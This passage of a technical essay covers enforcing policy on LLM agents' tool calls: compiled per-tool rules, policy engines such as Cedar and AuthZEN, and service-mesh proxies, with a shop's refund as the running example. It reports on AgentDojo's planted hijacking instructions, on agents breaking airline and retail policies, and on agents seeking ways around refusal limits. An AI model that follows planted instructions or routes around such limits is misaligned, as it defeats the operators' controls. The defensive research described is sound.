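### Generating checks from a written policy

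If people forget to write checks, software might write them from the company's policy. τ²-bench is well suited to testing this because its tools lack the checks that its policies call for. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's airline policy contains two warnings that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, so an agent's attempt to cancel an ineligible booking will succeed.

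*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns such a policy into rules for individual tools. It splits the document into clauses, and a language model matches each clause to a condition, such as "the user has not confirmed", and to the tools it should guard. The model can choose only from a fixed list of conditions, which people write in advance along with the code that evaluates them. Because the model's answers vary, the compiler runs this step five times. Ordinary code then checks every proposed rule against the tools' names and arguments, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. Rules that appear in a majority of the runs take effect, each with the policy sentence it came from.

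The checking step matters because many of the proposed rules could not have worked. The retail policy, for instance, tells the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two lookup tools that do the identifying. Every conversation would have stalled at once. Yu and colleagues counted these defects among 79 proposed rules for the airline and 53 for the shop:

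| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool can run only after it has already run | Customer lookup requires an identified customer | 0 | 4 |
| Read-only tools need the customer's confirmation | The customer must approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't take | An insurance condition on the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
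| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | A login requirement where no login tool exists | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | A compensation rule on every tool | 11 | 2 |

Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained after repairs, rejections and merging duplicates. In a separate run without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

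A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. For a phone company, the compiler turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues detect such errors by replaying old conversations through the rules. The ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

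To measure the results, they counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, since counting with the enforced rules would have been circular. The agent was a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model, and the same model had extracted the rules:

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, compiled rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, compiled rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
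| Share that break the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in the last row is statistically significant, but the airline agent became significantly more consistent over two to four attempts at the same task. The violation rates depend on how one reads the rule that customers must confirm changes. If a single "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the rates are 36.8% and 13.6% without compiled rules, and 2.6% and 5.3% with them.

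The remaining violations come mostly from missing checks, the problem that generating checks was meant to solve. Of the 40 violations in retail, 21 broke two rules that the compiler never produced, one on where a refund may go and one against exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 broke the confirmation rule, nearly all because the compiled version did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. The hand-written rules also originally missed refunds to the wrong card and same-item exchanges. After an audit exposed this, Yu and colleagues added both rules, and the measured violation rate under the compiled rules rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. A violation that neither set of rules covers would still go uncounted.

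Some rules block actions that the policy permits. The airline bans changes to basic economy flights, but the rule blocks the whole flight-change tool, which also handles permitted cabin upgrades. The hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so the violation count includes these upgrades.

Strict rules can block far more legitimate work in other settings. Yu and colleagues also wrote policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. In its Slack tasks, the compiled rules cut the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero, but they also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user had named, but many of the legitimate tasks involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading. An ownership check on refunds avoids this problem because the order record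 shows who owns the order, regardless of where the agent found the order number.

NOMOS attaches its rules to tools but enforces them in one gate between the agent and its tools, so another agent could call the same tools without being checked against the rules. Moving the rules into the tools would not be straightforward, because the confirmation rule depends on the conversation. That rule accounted for 61% of refusals in the airline tests and 84% in retail. A refund service could enforce it only if the harness sent trustworthy evidence of what the customer had agreed to.

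Other generators also rely on people or models for important steps. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the ToolGuard library writes guard code for each tool and regenerates it until it passes tests derived from examples that a language model made up. *PolicyGuard* (2026) notes that ToolGuard's guards rely on a mapping from policy to tools that people curate. *VeriGuard* (2025) formally verifies its functions, but a language model fills in their inputs while the agent runs, and the verification does not cover the model's mistakes.

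Sankar and colleagues relied more on human review. A language model drafted LEANGUARD's rules and people corrected them. The result was 45 rules for 43 tools, written in 583 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers proved that the checker permits a call only when the rules do, assuming that it receives accurate data and that every call passes through it. Agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it, but the zero follows from the design because the same rules were used to block calls and to count violations. A language model that judged conversations against the benchmark's full policy flagged 9.7% without the checker and 6.5% with the version that explains its refusals. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's errors.

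The proof cannot show that a rule is missing. But LEANGUARD's rules do restrict where a refund may go, unlike the rules NOMOS's compiler produced. When Sankar and colleagues later searched for permitted alternatives to refused calls, 64 of the 88 they found sent a refund to the order's original payment method.

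## The separate policy engine

A company can leave enforcement in its tools and still keep one set of rules if a separate component, the policy engine, makes the decisions. The refund service would send the details of each refund to the engine, receive a yes or a no, and act on it. The 200-pound limit would be stored as a rule in the engine instead of in the service's code. If the finance department lowered the limit to 150 pounds, somebody would edit that one rule, and every component that queries the engine would apply the new limit.

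Companies wanted a separate policy engine long before they had agents. In 2003 OASIS, a standards body, published the first version of XACML, a language for access rules. The current version describes large companies where the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments each manage part of the security policy, and mail and remote-access systems each enforce some of it through their own settings. In such companies, changing the policy is expensive and unreliable, and nobody can get a complete view of what is in force. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026), the draft of XACML's successor, repeats that passage almost unchanged.

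### Deciding and enforcing as separate roles

XACML divides the work among four roles, which the shop could fill like this:

| Role in XACML | What it does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy administration point | Creates the rules | The finance department's rule editor |
| Policy information point | Supplies facts that the rules need | The order database |
| Policy decision point | Evaluates the rules and returns a decision | The policy engine |
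| Policy enforcement point | Requests the decision and enforces it | The refund service, or a gateway in front of it |

One program can fill several roles. The per-tool check in the previous section filled the last three, and the programmer who typed in the limit filled the first.

A further component, the context handler, translates each enforcement point's request into a common format. A gateway works with an MCP message and the refund service works with a function call, so without translation the finance department would have to write a separate version of its rule for each format. Legg and Dangerville point out that a company can't realistically expect all its enforcement points to use one format.

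An XACML engine can return "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" if no rule covers the request, or "Indeterminate" if evaluation fails. It can also attach an obligation, an operation that the enforcement point should carry out along with the decision, such as notifying the finance department of a refund.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-207, uses a similar division. It splits the decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine makes and logs the decision. The administrator carries it out by instructing the enforcement point to open or close the connection and by issuing any credential the session needs. These instructions travel on a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries the application's traffic. Besides identity and written rules, the engine can use the state of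 the requesting device, reports of new attacks and logs of recent activity.

In this design, the engine mainly approves sessions, but a limit on refund amounts requires a decision for every call. If the shop approved one connection to the refund service per conversation, a refund of 1,800 pounds could go over the same connection as one of 180. Rose and colleagues call for repeated checks during a session, for instance when someone requests a new resource or behaves unusually, but they leave the frequency to each organization's policy.

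### The refund as a question for the engine

Suppose the refund service is the enforcement point. When the support agent requests 180 pounds for order 4417, the service verifies the customer's token, looks up the order and sends the engine a description of the refund. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a standard format for such requests, known as AuthZEN after the working group that produced it. The request names a subject, an action and a resource, and can add context:

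```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "customer", "id": "c-1093" },
  "action": { "name": "issue_refund" },
  "resource": {
    "type": "order",
    "id": "4417",
    "properties": {
      "customer": "c-1093",
      "paid_pence": 18000,
      "refunded_pence": 0,
      "fraud_hold": false
    }
  },
  "context": { "agent": "support-agent", "amount_pence": 18000 }
}
```

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The customer's identity comes from the token, and the order's properties come from the database. Many engines keep no data of their own, so the enforcement point has to send every fact the rules use.

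The engine evaluates its rules and returns a decision of true or false, which may include a reason. Under the standard, the enforcement point must block the action if the decision is false. If it is true, the service reserves the amount and sends the money.

The refund service still needs the database lock described in the previous section, and it now has to hold the lock while it waits for the engine. Otherwise the engine could receive the same total for two simultaneous requests and approve both.

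### The rule in Cedar

In Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses in AgentCore, the shop could express its policy as two rules. The finance department owns the first and the fraud team owns the second:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  resource.customer == principal &&
  context.agent == "support-agent" &&
  resource.refunded_pence + context.amount_pence <= resource.paid_pence &&
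  resource.refunded_pence + context.amount_pence <= 20000
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  resource.fraud_hold
};
```

Cedar calls the subject the principal. A small adapter converts the request into Cedar's terms, for example by turning the customer number on the order into a reference to a customer.

As in AgentCore, a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit", and Cedar denies a request that no rule permits, which is called default deny. Cedar evaluates each rule separately, so their order makes no difference. Four refund requests show how this works:

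| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 pounds on order 4417, which cost 180 | Matches | Does not match | Allow |
| A second 150 pounds on an order that cost 300 | Does not match, because the total would be 300 | Does not match | Deny |
| 180 pounds on an order with a fraud hold | Matches | Matches | Deny |
| 180 pounds on an order whose fraud-hold field is missing | Matches | Produces an error, so Cedar ignores it | Allow |

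Because "forbid" rules override "permit" rules, the fraud team can add a ban without reading the finance department's rules. The drawback is that the finance department can't grant an exception by itself. If staff need to refund a held order, the fraud team has to write that exception into its own rule.

The last row shows a risk, because Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. Skipping a "permit" rule can only make the result stricter, but skipping a "forbid" rule can allow the action it was meant to stop. This could happen if somebody renamed the fraud-hold field in the order database. Guan found the same weakness in agentgateway's deny rules, and the same remedy works here. If the "permit" rule also requires the fraud hold to be false, a missing field makes Cedar refuse the action. The shop can also check both the rules and the incoming facts against a Cedar schema, which describes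 the expected data.

Other languages combine rules differently. XACML lets the policy's author choose the method. The held order gets no refund under the "deny-overrides" method, but the same two rules would allow one under "permit-overrides". Open Policy Agent (OPA), the open-source engine in PayPal's gateway, uses a language called Rego, in which authors define what counts as permission. They normally include a line that makes refusal the default. If they leave it out and no rule matches, OPA returns no result, and the enforcement point has to treat that as a refusal.

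### Three ways to run an engine

The same rule can run in a central service, in a local process beside each enforcement point, or in a library inside the enforcement point. The choice determines how quickly a rule change takes effect and what each decision depends on.

With a central service, every enforcement point sends its requests over the network to one engine, usually running as several copies. A new rule can take effect everywhere almost at once, and the decisions collect in one place. But every refund then depends on both the network and the engine being available.

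The best-known central service is Google's Zanzibar, which Pang, Cáceres and colleagues described in *Zanzibar* (2019). It stores relationships such as "this person may edit this document" and answers permission checks for Drive, YouTube, Calendar and hundreds of other Google services. In 2019 it held trillions of these records and handled millions of checks a second, answering 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds. Over three years of use, it was available more than 99.999% of the time. A central engine can therefore be fast and reliable, though Google achieved this with copies of the data around the world and extensive caching. In the refund example, Zanzibar could confirm that order 4417 belongs to the customer, but its relationships contain no arithmetic, so another component would have to apply the 200-pound limit.

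Running the policy engine locally avoids a trip across the network for each decision. OPA often runs this way, as a small program on the same machine as the enforcement point. It periodically downloads the rules in a package called a bundle, and can keep using its current bundle if the central server becomes unreachable. However, copies may disagree for a while. If finance lowers the refund limit at noon and one copy doesn't fetch the new bundle until 12:05, refunds through that copy follow the old limit until then. Sasidharan and colleagues value keeping OPA's decisions separate from the rest of PayPal's gateway because engineers can replay a decision from the same inputs and test it.

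A policy engine embedded as a library needs no separate process. The refund service loads Cedar's library and calls it like any other function, so it can't lose its connection to the engine. But each service needs a way to get the current rules, and upgrading the engine means releasing every service again. The library runs in the same process as its caller, so an attacker who controls that process also controls the decision. That is acceptable in the refund service, where such an attacker could move the money anyway, but it makes a library a poor choice for a harness that runs scripts written by the model. *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026) cites an OWASP verification standard that requires the decision point to be isolated from the agent's execution environment.

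Published speeds for Cedar cover much less of the checking process than Zanzibar's do. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) compares how long Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego took to evaluate rules in three sample applications. Cedar was about 30 times faster than OpenFGA, an open-source engine modelled on Zanzibar, and roughly 40 to 80 times faster than Rego. The timings exclude network time and the time needed to fetch an order's details, so they don't predict how long a refund check would take.

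Cutler and colleagues also wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, the proof language Sankar and colleagues used for LEANGUARD. They proved that the model denies by default and that a matching "forbid" rule always takes precedence, and they tested the working engine against the model with many random inputs. This makes an error in the engine's logic unlikely, but the shop could still have chosen the wrong limit.

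### A common interface, and what it leaves open for MCP

Without a standard interface, a company that changes its policy engine has to change every enforcement point too. AuthZEN provides that interface, so the engine and the enforcement points can communicate regardless of how each works internally. The OpenID Foundation approved it as a final specification in January 2026, with 81 votes for, one against and 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). The text is no longer subject to revision, so vendors can build on it with little risk.

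An enforcement point can also send several questions in one request. A tool that copies a file, for example, needs permission to read the original and to write the copy. The enforcement point chooses whether the engine evaluates every question, stops at the first refusal or stops at the first permission. Stopping at the first permission would be a mistake for the copying tool, because the engine would permit the read and stop before checking the write.

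AuthZEN does not specify how to turn an MCP tool call into a request. The working group addresses this with COAZ, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN". The first draft, *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), had the tool server publish a mapping alongside each tool's description. A mapping for the refund tool would take the customer and the agent's identity from the token, and the order number and amount from the call's arguments. Either a gateway or the tool server could read the mapping, build the request and enforce the decision.

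If the request identifies both the agent and the customer, a rule can allow a refund only when the agent has permission to issue refunds and the customer owns the order. This guards against the confused deputy problem, in which a customer gets an agent to use its broader access to do something the customer isn't allowed to do.

However, the mapping uses only the call and the token, so it can't supply the order's owner or the total already refunded. The refund service can add these facts when it sends the request, but if a gateway sends the request, the engine has to look them up in the order database.

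On the working group's mailing list, Auto De Medeiros (2026) objected in *Updated COAZ proposal* that the proposal covered only tool calls and, apparently on purpose, did not set standard names for actions and resource types. The lack of standard names is a problem because a rule written for one server's "issue_refund" action will not match another server's "refund_order". Baran describes this kind of mismatch in practice, from when his company, Cerbos, connected the policy engine it sells to two different proxies. The rules for tools were the same, but Cerbos had to file them under different resource types because only one proxy put the server's name in front of each tool's name.

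In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that the MCP profile had become an official working group draft. In July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) presented it as two documents, a general framework and a binding for MCP. The binding has a default mapping for every MCP method, which individual tools can replace with their own, so the complaint that the proposal covered only tool calls no longer applies. In November, the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page still listed both documents as drafts. They must become Implementer's Drafts before they can be final, so a company that adopts them now should expect changes.

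Another draft, the Access Request and Approval Profile, deals with refunds above the limit. A plain refusal doesn't tell the agent that a manager could approve the refund, so the agent may look for a way around the limit. Under the profile, the engine still refuses but marks the request as one that somebody can approve. The agent then submits an access request and receives a handle it can use to resume later. Once a manager has approved, the engine evaluates the refund again instead of treating the approval as permission. This matters because another agent might have refunded the same order while the manager was deciding.

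### BeyondCorp and NIST's trial builds

Google's BeyondCorp used a central access control engine for applications across the whole company. As Ward and Beyer explained in *BeyondCorp* (2014), Google stopped treating its internal network as trusted, so working from a Google office gave employees no extra access to applications. It moved staff applications behind a proxy that employees could reach from the internet. For each request, the proxy consulted the engine, which considered who the employee was, which groups they belonged to, and whether their device was in the company's inventory and in good order.

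Google migrated gradually because many employees still depended on the old network in ways that nobody had recorded. It installed software on their machines to imitate the new network's restrictions. At first the software only logged the connections that the new network would have blocked. Once nearly all of a person's traffic was compatible, the software started blocking the rest, and Google later moved that person to the new network. AgentCore's log-only mode would let the shop introduce its refund rules in the same way.

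Supplying the engine with accurate facts proved harder than writing rules. *Design to Deployment at Google* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) reported that the device inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Different sources identified the same laptop in different ways, so Google had to work out which records belonged together. A typing error in a record could lock an employee out. An engine for agents needs similar data about which agents exist, who runs them and whom they serve. Few companies will have kept such records for as long as they have tracked laptops.

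BeyondCorp left some decisions to individual applications. *The Access Proxy* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes how the proxy enforced broad rules, such as which employees could reach an application, while the application made finer decisions about its own data. Google also had to wrap some traffic that didn't use web protocols so that it could pass through the proxy. Both points apply to agents. The shop could use the central engine to decide which agents may request refunds and let the refund service check who owns each order, and it would need some way to cover tools that don't use MCP.

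NIST has since tested whether companies could build such systems from commercial products. Its guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35, 2025) documents 19 example systems that it built with 24 technology companies. NIST began with identity-based systems, in a "crawl" phase and then a "run" phase, and later built designs that divide up the network. According to *Everything you need to know about NIST's new guidance in "SP 1800-35"*, the reference design mainly follows the identity-based approach, in which access depends chiefly on the privileges granted to the requester. In the crawl phase, existing identity-management products served as the policy engines. NIST advises companies to first inventory their users, devices and applications and then add components step by step, much as Google did.

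The demonstrations included requests from one service to another, the closest scenario to an agent calling a tool. These functional tests checked whether a system grants or blocks access correctly in a prepared scenario. They are good evidence that companies can buy the parts and make them work together, but they don't show how often such a system makes mistakes in daily use or how well it would judge the amount of a refund.

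### Why an engine stops nothing by itself

A policy engine receives a description of an action and returns a decision, but it has no control over the action itself. Even a perfect rule about refunds works only if the enforcement point queries the engine, describes the refund accurately and enforces the decision.

The engine fails most simply when nothing queries it. If a script run by the support agent sends a refund straight to the payment system, no enforcement point queries the engine, and the engine's log will not record the refund. Rose and colleagues write that no communication between a company's resources occurs without the approval of the engine and the administrator. This holds in a complete zero-trust network, where enforcement points cover every path, but installing an engine does not by itself provide that coverage.

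An enforcement point can also send the engine wrong facts. If a bug in the refund service always reports that earlier refunds total zero, the engine will approve one 150-pound refund after another. The engine can't detect this unless it looks up the total itself. Gazitt and colleagues accept that in their design the decision point must trust the enforcement point, which is responsible for enforcing the decision anyway.

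The enforcement point can also misread the engine's answer. An AuthZEN refusal arrives with HTTP status code 200, the code for a successful request, because the engine did answer the question. The refusal is in the body of the response. Code that checks only the status code would therefore pay every refund that the engine refuses. Tests that use only permitted refunds would not reveal the mistake, so each enforcement point needs at least one test in which the engine refuses.

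The sources disagree about whether to check the same call twice. Tulshibagwale and Olivier write in the February draft of COAZ that the gateway and the tool server can both query the engine, but that doing so is redundant. Baran cites guidance from CoSAI, an industry group on AI security, that requires authorization at every hop and again at the tool or data system where the action takes effect. The second check is redundant if both enforcement points send the engine identical facts and every call crosses the gateway. Neither condition holds in the shop, so the check at the refund service is the essential one, because that service has order records the gateway lacks and scripts may reach it directly.

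Using an engine for per-tool checks solves part of the problem described in the previous section. Twenty teams no longer each have to write the same refund or access rule correctly, and a correction to the rule reaches all of them. But each team still has to add a call to the engine in every function that can do harm, and it can forget that call as easily as it could forget to write a check.

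## Central rules enforced by many local proxies

A company can write its rules in one place and send them to many proxies, each of which enforces them on the traffic of the service beside it. Because the proxy does the checking, the team running the service cannot forget to query the policy engine. Bellovin proposed much the same division for company networks in *Distributed Firewalls* (1999), with each computer enforcing the rules itself.

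### From one firewall to many

A conventional firewall sits between a company's network and the internet and treats everyone inside as trusted. Bellovin argued that wider connectivity had undermined this assumption. Business partners could reach machines behind the firewall, while staff who worked from home were outside it. End-to-end encryption was also a problem, because the firewall usually lacked the keys to read the traffic. A year later, Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues pointed out in *Implementing a Distributed Firewall* that a firewall has no effect on traffic that never crosses it.

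Bellovin's remedy was to keep the policy central but enforce it on each machine. An administrator writes one set of rules, and the company's existing software installation tools deliver it to every machine. Each machine then accepts or rejects connections based on the rules and the sender's certificate, a cryptographic proof of identity that works wherever the sender is.

Bellovin's main example was email. Mail programs had a long history of security flaws, so most firewalls let outside mail reach only a few designated gateways. But inside the firewall, any computer could connect to any mail server. Under his rules, an internal mail server accepts connections only from the holder of the mail gateway's certificate, so a hijacked computer on the same network can't exploit the server's flaws.

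Local enforcement removes the bottleneck and gives the check better information. A firewall often has to infer whether an incoming packet answers an earlier request, but the machine that made the request has a record of it. Similarly, the refund service has better information than a gateway.

Bellovin also listed drawbacks. Users control their own machines and might edit the rules, though he thought a determined insider could get around a conventional firewall just as easily. Detecting intrusions becomes somewhat harder because every machine has to report suspicious connections to a central place. Rules written for one application also don't apply to others. An administrator might restrict Netscape and Internet Explorer, and a user might then innocently install Opera. A company that writes its rules as hooks for one agent harness has the same problem when a team adopts a different one.

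### How a service mesh distributes its rules

A service mesh applies this idea to the programs that make up a large application. In Istio, a widely used open-source mesh, the control plane is called istiod. It combines the administrators' rules with a current list of services and their locations, and sends each proxy its configuration. It also issues the certificates that identify the services. The proxies are copies of Envoy, which PayPal's gateway also uses.

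Suppose the refund service accepts requests at the address "/refunds". This Istio rule lets only the support agent call it:

```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: refund-callers
  namespace: shop
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: refund-service
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/support-agent"]
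    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["POST"]
        paths: ["/refunds"]
```

When the agent requests the refund of 180 pounds, network settings redirect the request to the agent's sidecar. That sidecar opens an encrypted connection to the refund service's sidecar, and the two exchange certificates. The receiving sidecar checks the caller's certificate and the request against the rule, then passes the request to the refund service or refuses it. Neither the agent nor the refund service contains any code for this.

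The rule identifies the calling program but does not limit the amount. Istio's built-in rules can match text in a request's headers, including facts from a customer's token, but they can't add up refunds or compare a total with 200 pounds. For those checks, the sidecar can send each request to a policy engine and enforce its decision, though the engine still has to get the order's details.

### Why Istio moved work out of the sidecars

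Running a proxy, or sidecar, for every service instance uses a lot of processing power and memory. According to Istio's *Performance and Scalability*, a sidecar handling 1,000 small requests a second uses about a fifth of a virtual processor and 60 MB of memory. Istio's test mesh has 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs), so at 60 MB each, their sidecars would use about 120 GB.

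Reserving capacity for each sidecar makes this worse. Istio's *Introducing Ambient Mesh* explains that administrators have to set aside enough memory and processor time for each sidecar's busiest moment, and tend to set aside too much. Much of that capacity sits idle, and other programs cannot use it. Installing or upgrading a sidecar also requires restarting the application beside it, and some applications break because their web traffic does not follow the HTTP standard closely enough for the proxy.

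Istio's answer, announced in 2022, was ambient mode, which splits the sidecar's work in two. Connection-level work (layer 4, or L4) includes encrypting traffic and deciding which services may connect. Request-level work (layer 7, or L7) involves reading each web request to apply rules about its address, headers or user. One small shared proxy on each machine, the ztunnel, does the L4 work for every service there. Separate proxies called waypoints do the L7 work, and only for services that need it.

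A ztunnel used about 12 MB of memory in Istio's tests, and a waypoint used 60 MB, the same as a sidecar. Waypoints save memory because a service needs fewer of them; one with 50 instances needs 50 sidecars but perhaps only five waypoints. If the 50 instances ran on ten machines with one ztunnel each, memory use would fall from about 3,000 MB to 420 MB. *Fast, Secure, and Simple*, Istio's November 2024 announcement of the stable release, reports savings of more than 90% in some cases.

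They could have saved still more by putting the L7 work in the shared proxy on each machine, but decided against it because Envoy was not designed to keep different customers' or teams' traffic apart, and L7 rules are complex enough to contain exploitable mistakes. The ztunnel avoids this risk by not reading web requests. OSTIF's *Istio Ztunnel Final Summary Report 1* (2025) describes an audit that found no significant flaws in it, though the auditors call their manual review "best-effort".

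For the shop, a ztunnel could decide whether the support agent may connect to the refund service, but a rule about the refund itself would need a waypoint, a sidecar or the service's own code.

### NIST's scores for four arrangements

Chandramouli, Butcher and Callaghan (2024), in *Service Mesh Proxy Models for Cloud-Native Applications*, compared the security of four arrangements for NIST, which published the work as SP 800-233:

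- **Sidecar:** a proxy beside each service instance does both the L4 and the L7 work.
- **Shared L4, L7 per service:** each machine has a shared L4 proxy, and each service has its own L7 proxies, as in Istio's ambient mode.
- **Shared L4 and L7:** every service on a machine shares its L7 proxy, and L4 work is also shared, sometimes inside the operating system. The Cilium mesh works this way.
- **In the application:** a library inside each service does all the work, under instructions from the control plane.

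They scored each arrangement against ten threats. For each threat, they rated impact and likelihood from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplied the two ratings to get the score. The scores are relative, so a likelihood of 3 means that an attack is more likely than under the other arrangements, not that it is likely. A threat that is the same under every arrangement gets 1 for both.

NIST (2024) announced the final version in October 2024. The scores below come from the public draft of July 2024, so anyone relying on a particular number should check it against the final text. Each cell gives impact times likelihood:

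| Threat | Sidecar | Shared L4, L7 per service | Shared L4 and L7 | In the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked L4 proxy leaks identities | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Hijacked application gives up its identity | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Attacker uses a stolen identity to reach business data | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
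| Attacker exploits a flaw in L7 processing | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Another tenant attacks through a shared L7 proxy | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Applications use outdated client libraries | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Denial of service | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Resource consumption | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
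| L4 component has excessive privileges | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Traffic bypasses the mesh | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Sum | 23 | 21 | 36 | 28 |

The draft prints totals of 22 and 37 for the two middle arrangements, but its own scores add up to 21 and 36.

Sidecars have a slightly worse total than the ambient arrangement, but 9 of their 23 points are for resource consumption, which costs money without directly weakening security. Chandramouli and colleagues leave out resource consumption when they make their recommendations. They also leave out stolen identities and excessive privileges, which they treat as about the same in every arrangement. For the other seven threats, the totals are 12 for sidecars, 17 for the ambient arrangement, 25 for libraries and 33 for fully shared proxies.

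Sidecars limit what an attacker gains from a hijacked proxy because each one serves a single service instance and holds a single identity. To get more identities, the attacker has to break into other sidecars separately. An attacker who hijacks an L4 proxy that serves a whole machine gets the identities of all the services on it.

The sidecar's weakness is that it shares a network space with the application, so an attacker who controls the application can easily reach the sidecar's keys. The table probably understates this risk. The draft describes the likelihood of a hijacked application as the same under every arrangement, yet scores it 1 for sidecars and 2 for the rest. Scoring it 2 throughout would raise the sidecar's total across the seven threats from 12 to 14, which is still the lowest.

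Sharing a pod with the application also makes the sidecar easier to bypass. Istio's developers say that ambient mode removes a container's ability to bypass its sidecar, which is a fair argument for the ztunnel because it runs outside the application's pod. Chandramouli and colleagues add that L7 rules in ambient mode depend on two settings, one to intercept the traffic and another to send it through the waypoint. If the shop got the second setting wrong, refund requests would arrive encrypted and authenticated, but nothing would have checked them against the L7 rules.

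The scores are expert judgments, not measurements. Multiplying them treats a threat rated high on both scales as nine times as serious as one rated low on both, which is hard to justify. The reasons behind the scores are more useful than small differences between the sums. The recommendations rest mainly on how much of each request the rules need to examine:

| Risk level | What the application needs | Recommended arrangement |
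|---|---|---|
| Low | Rules, logs and traffic limits based on network addresses and connections | Either arrangement with a shared L4 proxy. A library is usable. Sidecars expose L7 code that the application doesn't need |
| Medium | Rules about methods and users, logs that name the service and method, traffic limits per connection | Shared L4 with L7 per service, or a library in the application |
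| High | Rules about which user may reach which resource, plus logs and traffic limits for each request | Sidecar. Shared L4 with L7 per service is acceptable if the company can limit failures of the shared L7 proxy |

Refunds belong in the high-risk row because the shop has to check which customer owns which order. Chandramouli and colleagues expect the proxy to make an outside authorization call for every high-risk request, so even their most distributed arrangement relies on a separate decision point for the hardest rules.

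Some engineers are moving enforcement back into applications to reduce delays as well as memory use. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) puts the L7 rules in a library inside each application and leaves identity and routing to Cilium. It enforced 126 policies across 37 services with lower delays than Istio, Linkerd or Cilium alone. Like an embedded policy engine, such a library suits an ordinary service better than a harness that runs model-written scripts.

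### A sidecar for each agent

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose giving every agent a sidecar. A control plane, which the agents can't reach, writes the rules and sends them to the sidecars. Each sidecar intercepts its agent's external actions, including tool calls, web requests, messages to other agents, file access and operations on stored memory. It can allow an action, deny it, remove sensitive data from it or ask the user to approve it.

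A classifier in the sidecar sends each action to one of two engines. The deterministic engine applies fixed rules, such as which tools an agent may use and how often. It could check that the support agent may request refunds and that 180 pounds is below the limit. The semantic engine assesses actions that depend on context, such as the user's intent, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions. Tran and colleagues give the example of medical details, which are appropriate in a health application but not in a message to a restaurant-booking service. A rule that checks only whether the destination is approved would allow both uses.

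This is a reference design, and Tran and colleagues report no prototype or measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how often the semantic engine would make mistakes or how much it would slow an agent down. They acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the engine by manipulating the context the agent supplies. They criticize earlier defences for leaving privacy judgments to a language model, but their own control plane distributes a list of "approved models for semantic evaluation". Unless engineers can turn most privacy norms into fixed checks, as Tran and colleagues hope, the sidecar would still have some of the unreliability it is meant to remove.

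Tran and colleagues base their case for the network on the end-to-end argument, a principle of network design that puts a function at the endpoints when only the endpoints can carry it out completely. They reason that the agent is the relevant endpoint, and that a manipulated agent can't reliably block its own leaks. This is convincing for data leaving the company, where the recipient may be hostile, but less so for refunds, because the refund service is an endpoint too. The shop controls that service, which has the order records that the agent's sidecar lacks.

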